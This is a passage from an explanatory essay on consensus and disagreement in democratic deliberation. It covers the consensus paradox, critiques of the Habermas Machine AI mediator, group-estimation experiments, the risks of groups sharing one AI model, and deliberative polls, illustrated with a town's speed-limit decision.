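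Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, goes further, calling the pursuit of a universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy". She argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it rational hides the exercise of power that produced it. In her view, opponents should treat one another as legitimate adversaries and continue to fight. Yet adversaries need to agree at least on the rules of the contest. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer point out that Mouffe herself allows consensus some role, if only as a temporary settlement between forces.

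The political scientist Ian Shapiro objects that accountability comes from competition. Voters can punish a bad policy only if a rival party offers a different one, so politicians who agree on a common position before an election resemble firms that fix prices. Twenty residents without any power don't limit voters' choices in this way, but the objection becomes relevant if every party on the council adopts their statement because opposing it looks futile. Anyone who wants 30mph throughout would then have nobody to vote for.

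### How agreement might weaken later debate

Suppose the town does everything deliberative democrats ask, and all 21 residents come to support the split limit for reasons they have examined together. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer think this success creates a problem, which they call the consensus paradox. Deliberative democrats believe discussion should aim at agreement. They also believe it improves decisions because people with different views find the faults in one another's reasons. But agreement removes those different views, and with them much of what made the discussion useful.

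This matters because groups have to revisit decisions when facts change, and because an assumption from one debate can reappear in another. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer imagine a parliament that bans abortion by consensus because it regards the embryo as human. Years later, it has to decide whether scientists may use embryos in research. The decision depends on the same assumption, but nobody has contested it since the ban, so the members are badly prepared to examine it. On this argument, the closer a group comes to full agreement, the worse its later debates should be, even if it never reaches unanimity.

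Once people agree, three things could go wrong. Without opponents, they have little incentive to look for new arguments. They may also forget the old ones. John Stuart Mill warned that people who never have to defend an opinion come to hold it like a prejudice, with little grasp of the grounds for it. And those with private doubts may keep quiet because everyone else seems content. In the weak version of the hypothesis, people only stop finding new arguments, so later debates repeat the old ones. In the strong version, they also forget old arguments or hide their doubts, which would make later debates worse than the original.

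Three years later, a council would find it hard to tell these apart, since residents say nothing in any of them. But the remedies differ. If nobody remembers that the drivers worried about people missing the sign, a written record would help. If one driver remembers but doesn't like to say so, the council needs an anonymous survey or somebody whose job is to object.

Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer had no direct evidence for any of this. Their 2010 draft had the subtitle "Why deliberative agreement impedes rational discourse", which they turned into a question in the published article. The most closely related research was mixed. Laboratory studies had found that conflict can improve a group's decisions, but a study of parliaments found that politicians justified their positions better on less polarised issues. The two authors reply that the parliamentary study covered debates before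 a decision, whereas the paradox concerns what happens afterwards. That is fair, but they acknowledge that the laboratory studies have the same limitation, so those studies give the paradox little support.

They propose an experiment to test it. Groups with different levels of initial agreement discuss a policy, make a decision and write down their reasons. They later meet again with new information, and researchers count how many reasons they can now give for their decision and, more revealingly, how many against it. Some groups include a devil's advocate, a member told to disagree. A negative result, in which groups reason just as well after debate has stopped, would also be awkward for deliberative democrats, because it would suggest that continuing the debate may do little good.

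Wojciechowska (2019), in *Completely theorized agreements*, questions whether counting reasons is the right measure of good deliberation. A group deliberates well if it reaches the correct answer, and a group that is already correct loses nothing by having fewer arguments. People who agree on both the choice and the reasons for it, the case Wojciechowska has in mind, may even find it easier to correct themselves. If all 21 residents supported the split limit because they expected traffic to slow down near the school, they know which measurement would prove them wrong, whereas residents who signed for a dozen private reasons do not. But this helps only if they remember the reason and somebody takes the measurement.

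Another reply is that the twenty-one residents are only part of public life. Many deliberative theorists now judge a political system as a whole, in which a protest or a hostile newspaper can supply the dissent that one forum lacks. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer accept a similar view and suggest that democracies could cope with the paradox by protecting people who contest settled decisions. They mention judicial review, monitoring agencies, whistleblowing and civil disobedience, though a small town may have none of these readily available.

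### Solving a problem and making a prediction

*Deliberation and disagreement* (Landemore and Page, 2015) gives a reason to think that losing dissent matters more for some tasks than for others, though it was not a reply to Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer. When people are solving a problem, consensus is a good sign. Suppose the residents need to fit a crossing between a bus stop and a junction. Once somebody sketches a layout that works, the others can see that it does. If they all settle on it, that suggests nobody can think of a better one.

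Prediction is different because nobody can check the answer yet. Suppose three residents estimate how many minutes the bus will save under the split limit, and say 2, 5 and 8. The true figure turns out to be 4. Their average, 5, is out by one minute, although two of the three were further out than that. A general formula lies behind this:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions

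Here the average squared error is 7 and the variance is 6, and the difference, 1, is the squared error of the group's average. If the most confident resident persuades the others to say 8, the variance falls to zero and the group's squared error rises to 16. Agreement does no harm in itself, since the three would have done equally well by agreeing on 5. The danger is that discussion rewards confidence, and once people agree, their errors no longer offset one another. Landemore and Page therefore argue that groups making predictions should often stop while they still disagree and combine their separate estimates. They call this state of disagreement "positive dissensus".

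Most political decisions involve both problem-solving and prediction. Choosing where to put the crossing is problem-solving, and estimating the number of collisions over the next five years is prediction. Deciding how many minutes of delay a prevented injury is worth is a value judgment rather than either of these. The mathematical results about diverse problem-solvers assume that people share basic goals, and Estlund and Landemore note that differences in fundamental values would hamper the search for solutions. So Landemore and Page's distinction does not help with the conflicts between values that concerned Berlin.

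Even in problem-solving, agreement is a good sign only if people know enough. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* describes a computer model of groups whose members have conflicting interests. With limited information, they can reach a consensus that would break down if they had full information. Some of the simulated groups consist of "diplomats", who avoid disagreement by arguing for a second-best option. People in a real group like that might never discover that their interests conflict.

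### What the chance to reverse a decision is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave an argument for keeping options open that does not depend on any theory of democracy. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how valuable it will be. Because development is irreversible and waiting keeps both choices available, a decision-maker who expects to learn more should demand a higher return before developing, even if they are indifferent to risk.

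The same reasoning applies to the town's speed limit. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the split limit is a mistake, and a mistake would mean a loss of 10 units a year for the town over ten years. If the council can never change the limit, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20 units.

Suppose the council reviews the limit after two years. If the limit is wrong, open debate gives the council a 0.8 chance of discovering this, and replacing the signs then costs 5. If the limit is right, the council still has a 0.1 chance of overturning it, at a loss of 80. With the review, the expected loss from a wrong limit is 20 for the first two years, plus 0.2 × 80 for the chance that the council misses the mistake, plus 0.8 × 5 for new signs, which makes 40. The expected loss from a right limit is 0.1 × 80, or 8. Since the limit is wrong one time in five, the overall expected loss is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 ×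 8 = 14.4.

Finally, suppose the residents have agreed so thoroughly that the critics have fallen silent. The review now has only a 0.3 chance of catching a mistake, but also only a 0.02 chance of overturning a good limit.

| | Loss if the limit is wrong | Loss if the limit is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Review with open debate | 40 | 8 | 14.4 |
| Review after critics fall silent | 77.5 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

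On these numbers, silencing the critics leaves the town 2.4 units worse off. Postponing the open review from year two to year five would do the same harm, if overturning a good limit loses 10 units for each remaining year. But seeking consensus may also improve the original decision, and this benefit would outweigh the harm if it cut the chance of a mistake from 0.2 to below about 0.17.

The result depends heavily on how often open debate overturns a good policy, which manipulation can make more likely. A bus company that wants 30mph back could flood the review with misleading figures. If that raised the chance of a wrongful reversal from 0.1 to about 0.14, the town would do just as well if critics stayed silent. At about 0.19, it would do no better than with no review. So the argument that agreement protects against manipulation and the argument that dissent helps find mistakes concern different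 numbers in the same calculation.

Some of these numbers could be estimated from evidence. The council's accounts would show what new signs cost. Researchers could estimate the two review rates by giving groups a decision that the researchers know to be right or wrong, letting the groups agree to different degrees, and bringing them back later with new information. The experiment that Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer propose could do this if researchers scored the decisions as well as counting reasons. Experiments with known answers can also show whether groups that must agree make fewer initial mistakes, though a rate measured on puzzles may not apply to decisions about roads.

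The harm a mistake does each year is harder to estimate. Collision records and bus timetables provide some of the data, but somebody has to decide how to weigh injuries against travel time, and parents and drivers disagree about that. They might not even agree on which outcomes count as mistakes. The calculation is therefore much more useful when people disagree about what a policy will do than when they disagree about what matters.

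### Three critiques of the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine can finish only with a joint statement, so a group whose positions are irreconcilable cannot report that as its result. Participants also write in private and never answer one another, so any who change their minds do so in response to a text that the program selected for its likely appeal, not to an opponent's argument. The designers chose the topics too, by having a language model generate questions and then removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández grants that organisers could let participants choose the topic instead. The study examined only the published design, not the machine in use.

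In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who see a machine's statement as neutral may examine it less critically, and that the tool could become a "consensus machine". The designers measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another. A high score might therefore reflect a compromise in wording that did not address the underlying tensions.

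In the most sweeping of these arguments, Wichers claims that any AI system must optimise for something, and that designers who make one optimise for agreement have already decided that agreement is the goal. In her view, better training cannot fix this because the problem is having such an objective at all. She contrasts the machine with tools such as the chatbot of the Japanese party Team Mirai, which gathered voters' views without trying to reconcile them.

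Tessler and colleagues have a reply to all three, because they count a record of disagreement as common ground and treat the machine's output as a proposal. They take the aim of narrowing a dispute to the points that really divide people from Gutmann and Thompson.

The designers are right about authority. The town's council would still have to vote on a statement from the Habermas Machine, and the four residents who refused to sign could campaign against it. This counts against Wichers's claim that the machine, unlike citizens' assemblies, does not leave the final judgement to political actors.

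The basic design also allows a record of disagreement. One of the program's candidate statements could read, "We all want children to cross safely, but we disagree about whether drivers will notice a change of limit." If the residents preferred that statement to a vaguer one, and the program predicted this, the statement would win. This counts against Wichers's claim that the fault cannot be repaired, since a system can seek endorsement for an accurate account of a disagreement.

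However, that possibility is not yet evidence. The designers say the statements in their 2024 experiments took the form "We believe", so Palomo Hernández's objection applies to the procedure people actually used. Participants might also prefer a warm, vague statement to one that makes room for their opponents' case. Tessler and colleagues themselves worry that seeking endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland texts with little content.

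A record of disagreement also requires a kind of agreement, because everyone has to accept the same description of what divides them. This is close to what List calls meta-agreement, and Ottonelli and Porello's objection to meta-agreement applies here too. A statement about road signs would leave out the view of a driver who thinks the real issue is whether the council listens to people outside the town centre. Somebody also has to decide that the program should look for statements of this kind, and Wichers is right that the participants have no say in that choice.

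Sætra's worry is a hypothesis about readers. The designers report that people found the machine's statements more impartial than those of human mediators. This is the condition that worries Sætra, but it does not show that anyone read the statements less carefully. Participants' opening opinions and their critiques of the first winning statement could also form a fuller record of dissent than most meetings leave. In the town, that record would include the drivers' warning about the sign. The council could consult it at the two-year review only if the organisers had kept and published the drafts, not just the final statement.

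## Group experiments with known answers: when agreement improves judgement and when it spreads error

The Welsh town could wait years to learn whether the split limit was a mistake. Researchers studying whether agreement makes errors harder to correct therefore prefer questions with known answers. Participants estimate a crime figure or the number of sweets in a jar, or pick the best of four job candidates, and the researchers compare the group's answer with the correct one.

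### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and seated them in separate cubicles. Each student answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and estimated each answer five times. For two questions the students saw nobody else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every member's estimates. The researchers paid students only for accuracy, not for conforming.

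When students could see others' answers, their estimates became more similar, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The true figure tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, rather than in the middle. Yet the students were more confident than on questions they answered alone.

This can happen with the three residents who guessed that the split limit would save the bus 2, 5 and 8 minutes, when the true saving was 4. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, their new guesses are 4.25, 5 and 5.75. The average is still 5, no closer to the truth, but the truth now lies below all three guesses instead of between two of them. A council that saw only the final figures would think a saving of four minutes unlikely.

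The residents still benefited, because two of them are now much closer to the truth. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes the same point about the Zurich students. If the spread of estimates shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen, and a later reanalysis of the data confirmed that it had. But outsiders could no longer see the disagreement that would have warned them to be careful.

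In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment, for which they recruited 1,360 people online to do tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food. Most participants were in networks of 40. They answered three times, and between answers they saw the average estimate of their contacts. In 13 networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other 13 one randomly chosen member had far more than the rest. Another eight groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

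| | Spread of estimates | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of contacts | Fell by 43% | Fell by 10% |
| One central member | Fell by 42% | No reliable change |
| No contact | Fell by 3% | No reliable change |

Estimates converged almost equally in both kinds of network, so convergence alone is weak evidence that a group is learning. The networks of equals improved because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise less, which pulled the others towards them. In the bus example, suppose the resident who said 8 is unsure and gives that guess a weight of only one fifth. This resident then moves to 4.4 instead of 5.75, and the group's average falls from 5 to 4.55.

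In the centralised networks, the result depended on one person's first guess. When that guess moved the others towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43 per cent, and when it moved them away, the error rose by 19 per cent. An AI mediator that sends everyone the same draft is also directly connected to every participant. A draft built from all their views should be a better guide than one stranger's guess, but any slant in it would reach everyone at once.

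Becker argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of the size found in the later experiment. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer another reason for the conflicting results. They reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. The Zurich guesses were very lopsided. The true number of murders was 198, and half the students first guessed 170 or less, but a few huge guesses raised the average first estimate to 838. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that showing students such an inflated average raised their low guesses towards the truth by luck.

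### Small groups that talk

Participants in these experiments saw numbers but could not explain them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each one alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

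The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of just four groups gave 49 per cent less error than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 individuals. A second chance to think cannot explain this, because on questions that the groups did not discuss, the error of the average fell by less than 3 per cent between the first and second answers.

Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups' answers further apart. Some groups' answers ended up too high and others too low, so averaging across groups cancelled much of the error. The tendency to extremes that worries critics of deliberation was useful here because the groups were separate.

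The result supports consensus less strongly than it first appears to. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. People's private answers after the discussion also averaged out closer to the truth overall than the agreed answers did, though this varied by question. Drawing those private answers from different groups reduced the error by a further 26 per cent. The audience therefore benefited from the discussion and from keeping groups separate, but recording one common answer per group added nothing overall. Every group had to agree on an answer, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion would have been as useful without that requirement.

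In a laboratory follow-up, 100 people rated statements about how their groups had reached their answers. They gave the highest rating, an average of 7.7 out of 10, to the statement that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. They rated simple averaging much lower.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups also benefit from talking because their members know different things. Psychologists call a problem a "hidden profile" when no member can find the best option from their own information but the group could find it by pooling what everyone knows. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, built one around an airline choosing a pilot from four candidates. Students worked in groups of three, and each student received a different selection of facts.

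| Candidate | What each member read | What the group knew together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
| C | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

Candidate C was clearly the best, but each of the three group members had reason to prefer someone else. They all knew the same strengths of A, B and D, but each knew only two of the six weaknesses. The researchers asked students privately for their preferences, then put them in groups with different amounts of disagreement. Every group had to decide unanimously.

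When all three members began by favouring the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups (7 per cent) chose the right one, C. When members disagreed but nobody favoured C, 12 of 46 groups (26 per cent) chose C. When one member favoured C from the start, 26 of 42 (62 per cent) did. All 19 groups whose members had every fact chose correctly.

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, apparently because it kept people talking. Groups with dissent talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent in groups without it. The members of one like-minded group mentioned no facts. They stated their preferences, saw that these matched and chose that candidate. It made no difference to the success rate whether one member dissented or all three wanted different candidates.

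The experiment is evidence against starting with agreement or settling for the first sign of it. It is not evidence against requiring unanimity before a group can stop, as the jury must in *12 Angry Men*, because all the groups had to agree in the end. But the gap between 7 and 26 per cent was only just statistically significant, and a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit from dissent, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that experiment created disagreement poorly. The researchers also could not decide at random who would favour C, so the students who did may have been better at the task.

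### Sharing results too quickly

All these participants had a fixed set of facts. A council that has chosen a speed limit will receive new facts, but what it learns depends on which limits somebody tries. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) models researchers whose evidence also depends on which options they try, and shows how good communication could lead them to abandon the better one.

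Four medical researchers consider a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two doubters stay with the old treatment, and the two optimists test the new one. Both optimists are unlucky and get a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, so she would run another test. If her colleague shares the other bad result, the odds drop to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and she stops testing. By then all four researchers' probabilities are below one half. They use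 the old treatment, whose success rate they already know, and learn nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both tests go wrong like this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

No rule stops the four from trying the new treatment again, so their decision is legally reversible. But it lasts because it keeps them from getting the evidence that could overturn it.

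Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In some groups, the researchers formed a circle and heard only from the colleague on each side, while in others everyone heard from everyone. The circles took longer but settled on the better option more often, because a run of misleading results influenced only nearby researchers while others kept testing.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit is fragile. Zollman had given the two options nearly identical success rates, 0.5 and 0.501. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per member each round, the circle's advantage fell below 2 per cent once the better option's rate reached 0.51, and it vanished at 0.525. With the original rates but 100 researchers, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the circle did so in every run, but full sharing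 took about 20 rounds and the circle took 1,977.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when a group is small, its data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. One town's main road might meet all three conditions, since it probably has few serious collisions in a year. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather share all the data and prevent a hasty decision in other ways, such as agreeing beforehand how much evidence is enough or having some people keep testing the less popular option. They consider another of Zollman's results, that a group needs a variety of opinions for a while before it settles, much more robust. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that ways of preserving this variety can do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work.

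Real people also differ from Zollman's researchers. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) found that participants in laboratory networks reacted too little to new information and copied better-informed neighbours too seldom. Such people are less likely to rush to a shared mistake but slower to learn from one another. Real people can also explain how much evidence they have. *Natural language communication enables groups to overcome unrepresentative private evidence* reports two experiments, with 2,249 people in networks of four, in which conversation helped groups whose members had each seen a misleading sample.

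### When every group consults the same AI

The live audience did well because separate groups made different mistakes. If every group consults the same language model, their mistakes may line up. Suppose groups err upwards as often as downwards, each has an expected squared error of 16, and the correlation between any two groups' errors is r. If m groups average their answers, then

expected squared error of the average = 16 × (r + (1 − r)/m)

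If the groups' errors are unrelated, using four groups reduces the figure from 16 to 4. If a shared model raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, four groups reduce it only to 10, and even forty only to 8.2. A more accurate model could still make up for this by lowering each group's error.

Agreement between people who share a source can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and four people each tell a neighbour the answer it gave them. If the neighbour had no view beforehand and knows they all asked the same chatbot, she should be 70 per cent sure the answer is right, but if she mistakes them for independent witnesses who are each right 70 per cent of the time, she should be 97 per cent sure.

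People seem more likely to notice that a model is wrong when they also hear the opposing argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with two possible answers to each question. When a single AI argued for one answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, people's accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent, no better than guessing. When two AIs argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote after such debates raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent.

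Both debaters were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so an instruction to argue the other side was enough to produce useful dissent. The correction may not have extended to related questions, however. When the researchers tested people on one that hadn't been debated, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Panels of AI judges did worse than human panels. No way of combining their judgements significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed the question, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs, even though the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of varied judges. The judges were weaker models than the debaters, so these results may not hold for stronger judges. But they suggest that organisers should not check one model's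 work by asking several copies of it to agree.

A shared model could also remove the facts that a group most needs. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost before translation*, found that as AI systems passed text on, hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out, and when several viewpoints competed, weaker but valid points disappeared. Human readers found the resulting text more credible but remembered its facts less well. In the pilot experiment, each hidden weakness of A, B and D was a small point that one person knew. An AI summary that filtered out such points would leave the group with the misleading picture its members started with.

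Discussion might still correct a bad suggestion from a shared model. *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias* finds, in a preregistered experiment with 1,600 people, that exchanging information in a network can correct the pull of an arbitrary first number on later estimates. A chatbot's wrong answer may be harder to correct because it comes with reasons. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that groups easily go wrong when a question suggests a single compelling but false answer. Participants who initially said they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong.

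None of these experiments measured how much more similar the errors of separate human groups become when they share a model. Researchers could measure this by giving some groups the same assistant and others different ones, planting the same mistake in several of them, and comparing the groups' errors and how often anyone objected.

### From job candidates to a speed limit

The council could use these results for the factual parts of its decision. Twenty residents could sit at four tables of five. Each would estimate in writing how many minutes the bus would save under the split limit, discuss the estimate at the table and then write a second one privately. The council would average the second estimates and publish their spread. If the tables used AI for background information, each could use a different system, or ask its system to argue both for and against the first answer it gave.

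The lesson about hidden facts also applies to questions with no known right answer, because organisers can still check how much of what participants knew came up in the discussion. But the students choosing a pilot knew that a right answer existed and all wanted to find it, whereas residents have competing interests. A resident who wants the split limit has little reason to mention that a similar sign failed in the next town.

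Value judgements differ from factual estimates because they have no correct answer. Becker's networks improved because people who were nearer the truth tended to hold their ground. A parent may be equally stubborn about how many minutes of delay a prevented injury is worth, but not because the parent is nearer a true figure. Averaging the parent's view with a driver's produces a compromise that may be fair, but it doesn't cancel out errors. Lorenz and colleagues expect people to follow one another even more when a question has no correct answer, though they did not test this.

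The experiments with people also measured how well groups reached an answer, but not how well they later abandoned one, which is the subject of the consensus paradox. The pilot task would suit the follow-up experiment that Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer propose. Researchers could tell the groups that their chosen pilot was performing badly, then compare how readily the groups that had agreed from the start and the groups that had argued first changed their minds.

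## Deliberative polls: informed opinion change without a demand for agreement

Deliberative polls measure how participants' opinions change between the first questionnaire and the last, because researchers can't score an opinion on whether Australia should keep the Queen as they can a guess about a murder rate. Between the questionnaires, participants talk in small groups and question panels of experts. Moderators have instructions not to steer them towards or away from consensus.

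### What a control group and a follow-up can show

Suppose the Welsh council invites 200 randomly chosen residents to spend a weekend discussing the speed limit, and support for the split limit rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Part of that rise may have another cause. If a car injured a child near the school that month, for example, opinion may have shifted all over town. The council can check by putting the same questions to a control group of similar residents who stay at home. If support in that group rose from 40 to 50 per cent, the weekend accounts for only ten of the twenty points.

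Answering the same questionnaire twice can also change people's answers. In *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), the control groups of two large online polls answered the survey twice without any discussion, and the spread of their opinions still narrowed on 69 of 71 questions in one poll and 43 of 44 in the other. Without a control group, an organiser might have attributed this convergence to good discussion.

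A follow-up survey needs to include the control group too. Suppose that a year later 60 per cent of the participants still support the split limit, but so do 60 per cent of the controls. The participants' opinions have lasted, but the weekend no longer makes any difference to support for the limit.

Even in a well-run poll, people who give up a weekend for politics may differ from those who won't, and participants who answer the follow-up may differ from those who ignore it. A control group also can't show whether the briefing was fair, because every participant received the same one. If the briefing exaggerated the number of accidents, participants would change their minds and controls would not, just as if they had learned something true. To detect a slant, the council would have to give different briefings to different groups.

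### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

*Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean, 2013) covers nine polls and thirteen issues. Six electricity companies in Texas asked people how to meet future demand, and three of them also asked about broader goals such as low cost and a clean environment. The other polls were about Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and, in New Haven, Connecticut, whether to expand the airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property tax revenue.

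In a large sample, somebody's ranking nearly always breaks the single-peaked pattern, so the researchers measured how close each group came. For every possible order of the options along a line, they counted the people whose rankings were single-peaked on it. A group's score is the share of people who fit the best line. In the Welsh town's original majority cycle, the line x, y, z fits the parents and the bus users but not the drivers, so the score is 14/21, or 0.67. Once the drivers moved the split limit up to second place, the score was 1. If nobody ranks two options equally, the lowest possible score with k options is

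2ᵏ⁻¹ / k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. That gives 0.67 for three options, 0.33 for four and 0.13 for five.

The researchers also tested participants' factual knowledge on ten of the thirteen issues. The share of correct answers rose by 21.8 percentage points on average. The last two columns of the table divide participants by how much they knew at the end.

| Public attention before the poll | Change in score, everyone | Better informed | Less informed |
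|---|---|---|---|
| Little (electricity policies, tax sharing) | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate (electricity goals) | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High (airport, monarchy, head of state) | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |
| All issues | +0.101 | +0.147 | +0.052 |

The average score rose only on issues that had received little or moderate attention, and the pattern holds after a rough correction for the number of options. A likely reason is that people had already argued about the monarchy for years, so a weekend of deliberation added little. This partly supports Riker, who expected a common dimension only on minor issues. List, Luskin and colleagues reply that an issue, such as electricity supply in Texas, can be important without being in the news.

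On every issue tested, people who knew more at the end of the weekend also moved further towards a common line. The researchers take this as evidence that participants were thinking about the options and not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. This is suggestive, but people were not randomly assigned to learn more, and attentive people may also be quicker to notice what their party thinks. On the airport and head-of-state questions, less informed participants scored lower partly because the best-fitting line changed during the poll and many of them kept rankings that fitted the old one.

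None of this required people to agree on the answer. The researchers measured substantive agreement as the chance that two randomly drawn first choices match, calculated by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results. Agreement rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. In the poll for SWEPCO, one of the Texas companies, 69 per cent of those who named a first choice initially chose new wind or solar power. Afterwards only 29 per cent did, while 51 per cent put energy conservation first. Agreement fell from 0.52 to 0.37, but the share of people whose rankings fitted a common line rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

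Participants had come to disagree more about what to do, but their rankings increasingly fitted a single dimension, meaning that they were closer to agreeing on what the dispute was about. In the Australian poll, by contrast, support for a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 to 64 per cent of first choices. This was the largest gain in agreement on any issue, but it came with the largest fall in the single-peakedness score. Agreement and single-peakedness moved in opposite directions on eleven of the thirteen issues, but the correlation between their changes was modest, at −0.31, and thirteen cases are too few to establish a rule.

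Part of the rise in Texas may have come from people forming a ranking for the first time, rather than bringing an existing one into line with everyone else's. Before the SWEPCO weekend, only 149 of the 232 participants had a first choice among the energy policies, and afterwards 224 did. Two other Texas polls had similar jumps. This cannot explain the largest rise, on tax sharing in New Haven, where only ten more people had a first choice at the end but the number who fitted the common line rose from 68 to 106 out of 132.

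The figures also provide limited evidence about whether deliberation removes majority cycles, because every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion. Higher scores make a cycle less likely, so deliberation may have made these majorities more robust.

More strikingly, the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues, and the best line changed on a slightly different eight. In the Australian poll, the winner changed from a directly elected president to an appointed one, whereas direct election remained the winner among 227 people who had declined to take part and 3,439 others surveyed after the referendum. A weekend of discussion can evidently change which option wins, as organisers hope, but this gives considerable power to whoever writes the briefing and the list of options. In New Haven, for instance, the four options for sharing tax ran from full local control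 to compulsory sharing, so the organisers had supplied a natural line before discussion began.

### What the discussion itself contributes

Besides attending the formal sessions, participants in a deliberative poll read the briefing at home, talk to friends about the coming event and chat over dinner, and any of this could change their minds. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) used the New Haven poll to separate the effect of the formal sessions from these other influences. They divided 132 participants into sixteen small groups and randomly chose eight to discuss the airport first and tax sharing second, while the other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered the same questions before the event, after the first session and at the end.

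On tax sharing, each half of the sample moved mainly when it discussed the subject:

| Share fitting the common line on tax sharing | Before | After first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Discussed the airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Opinions followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, the half that discussed tax sharing first moved 0.31 towards non-compulsory sharing and away from local control during the first part of the poll. The other half did not move until it discussed the issue, and then it moved 0.32. In each half, the Condorcet winner changed from state incentives to voluntary agreements between towns while that half was discussing the issue.

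The order mattered much less for the airport. Opinions shifted a little towards ending passenger flights, but the difference between the two halves was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the shift came before the second session, even among people who had not yet discussed the airport, so reading and talking at home may explain much of it. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and only seven on tax sharing, which again suggests that formal discussion has the most effect when people have heard little about the issue.

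Each session of the experiment combined small-group conversation with questions to a panel of experts, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. An AI tool that lets people exchange written opinions but gives them nobody to question might not have the same effect.

### America in One Room, ten months later

In September 2019, the organisers of "America in One Room" brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters served as controls. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported that participants became much less polarised in their policy views and less hostile towards the other party. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports, for example, that support among Republicans for taking fewer refugees fell from 66 to 34 per cent, and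 support among Democrats for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 83 to 59 per cent.

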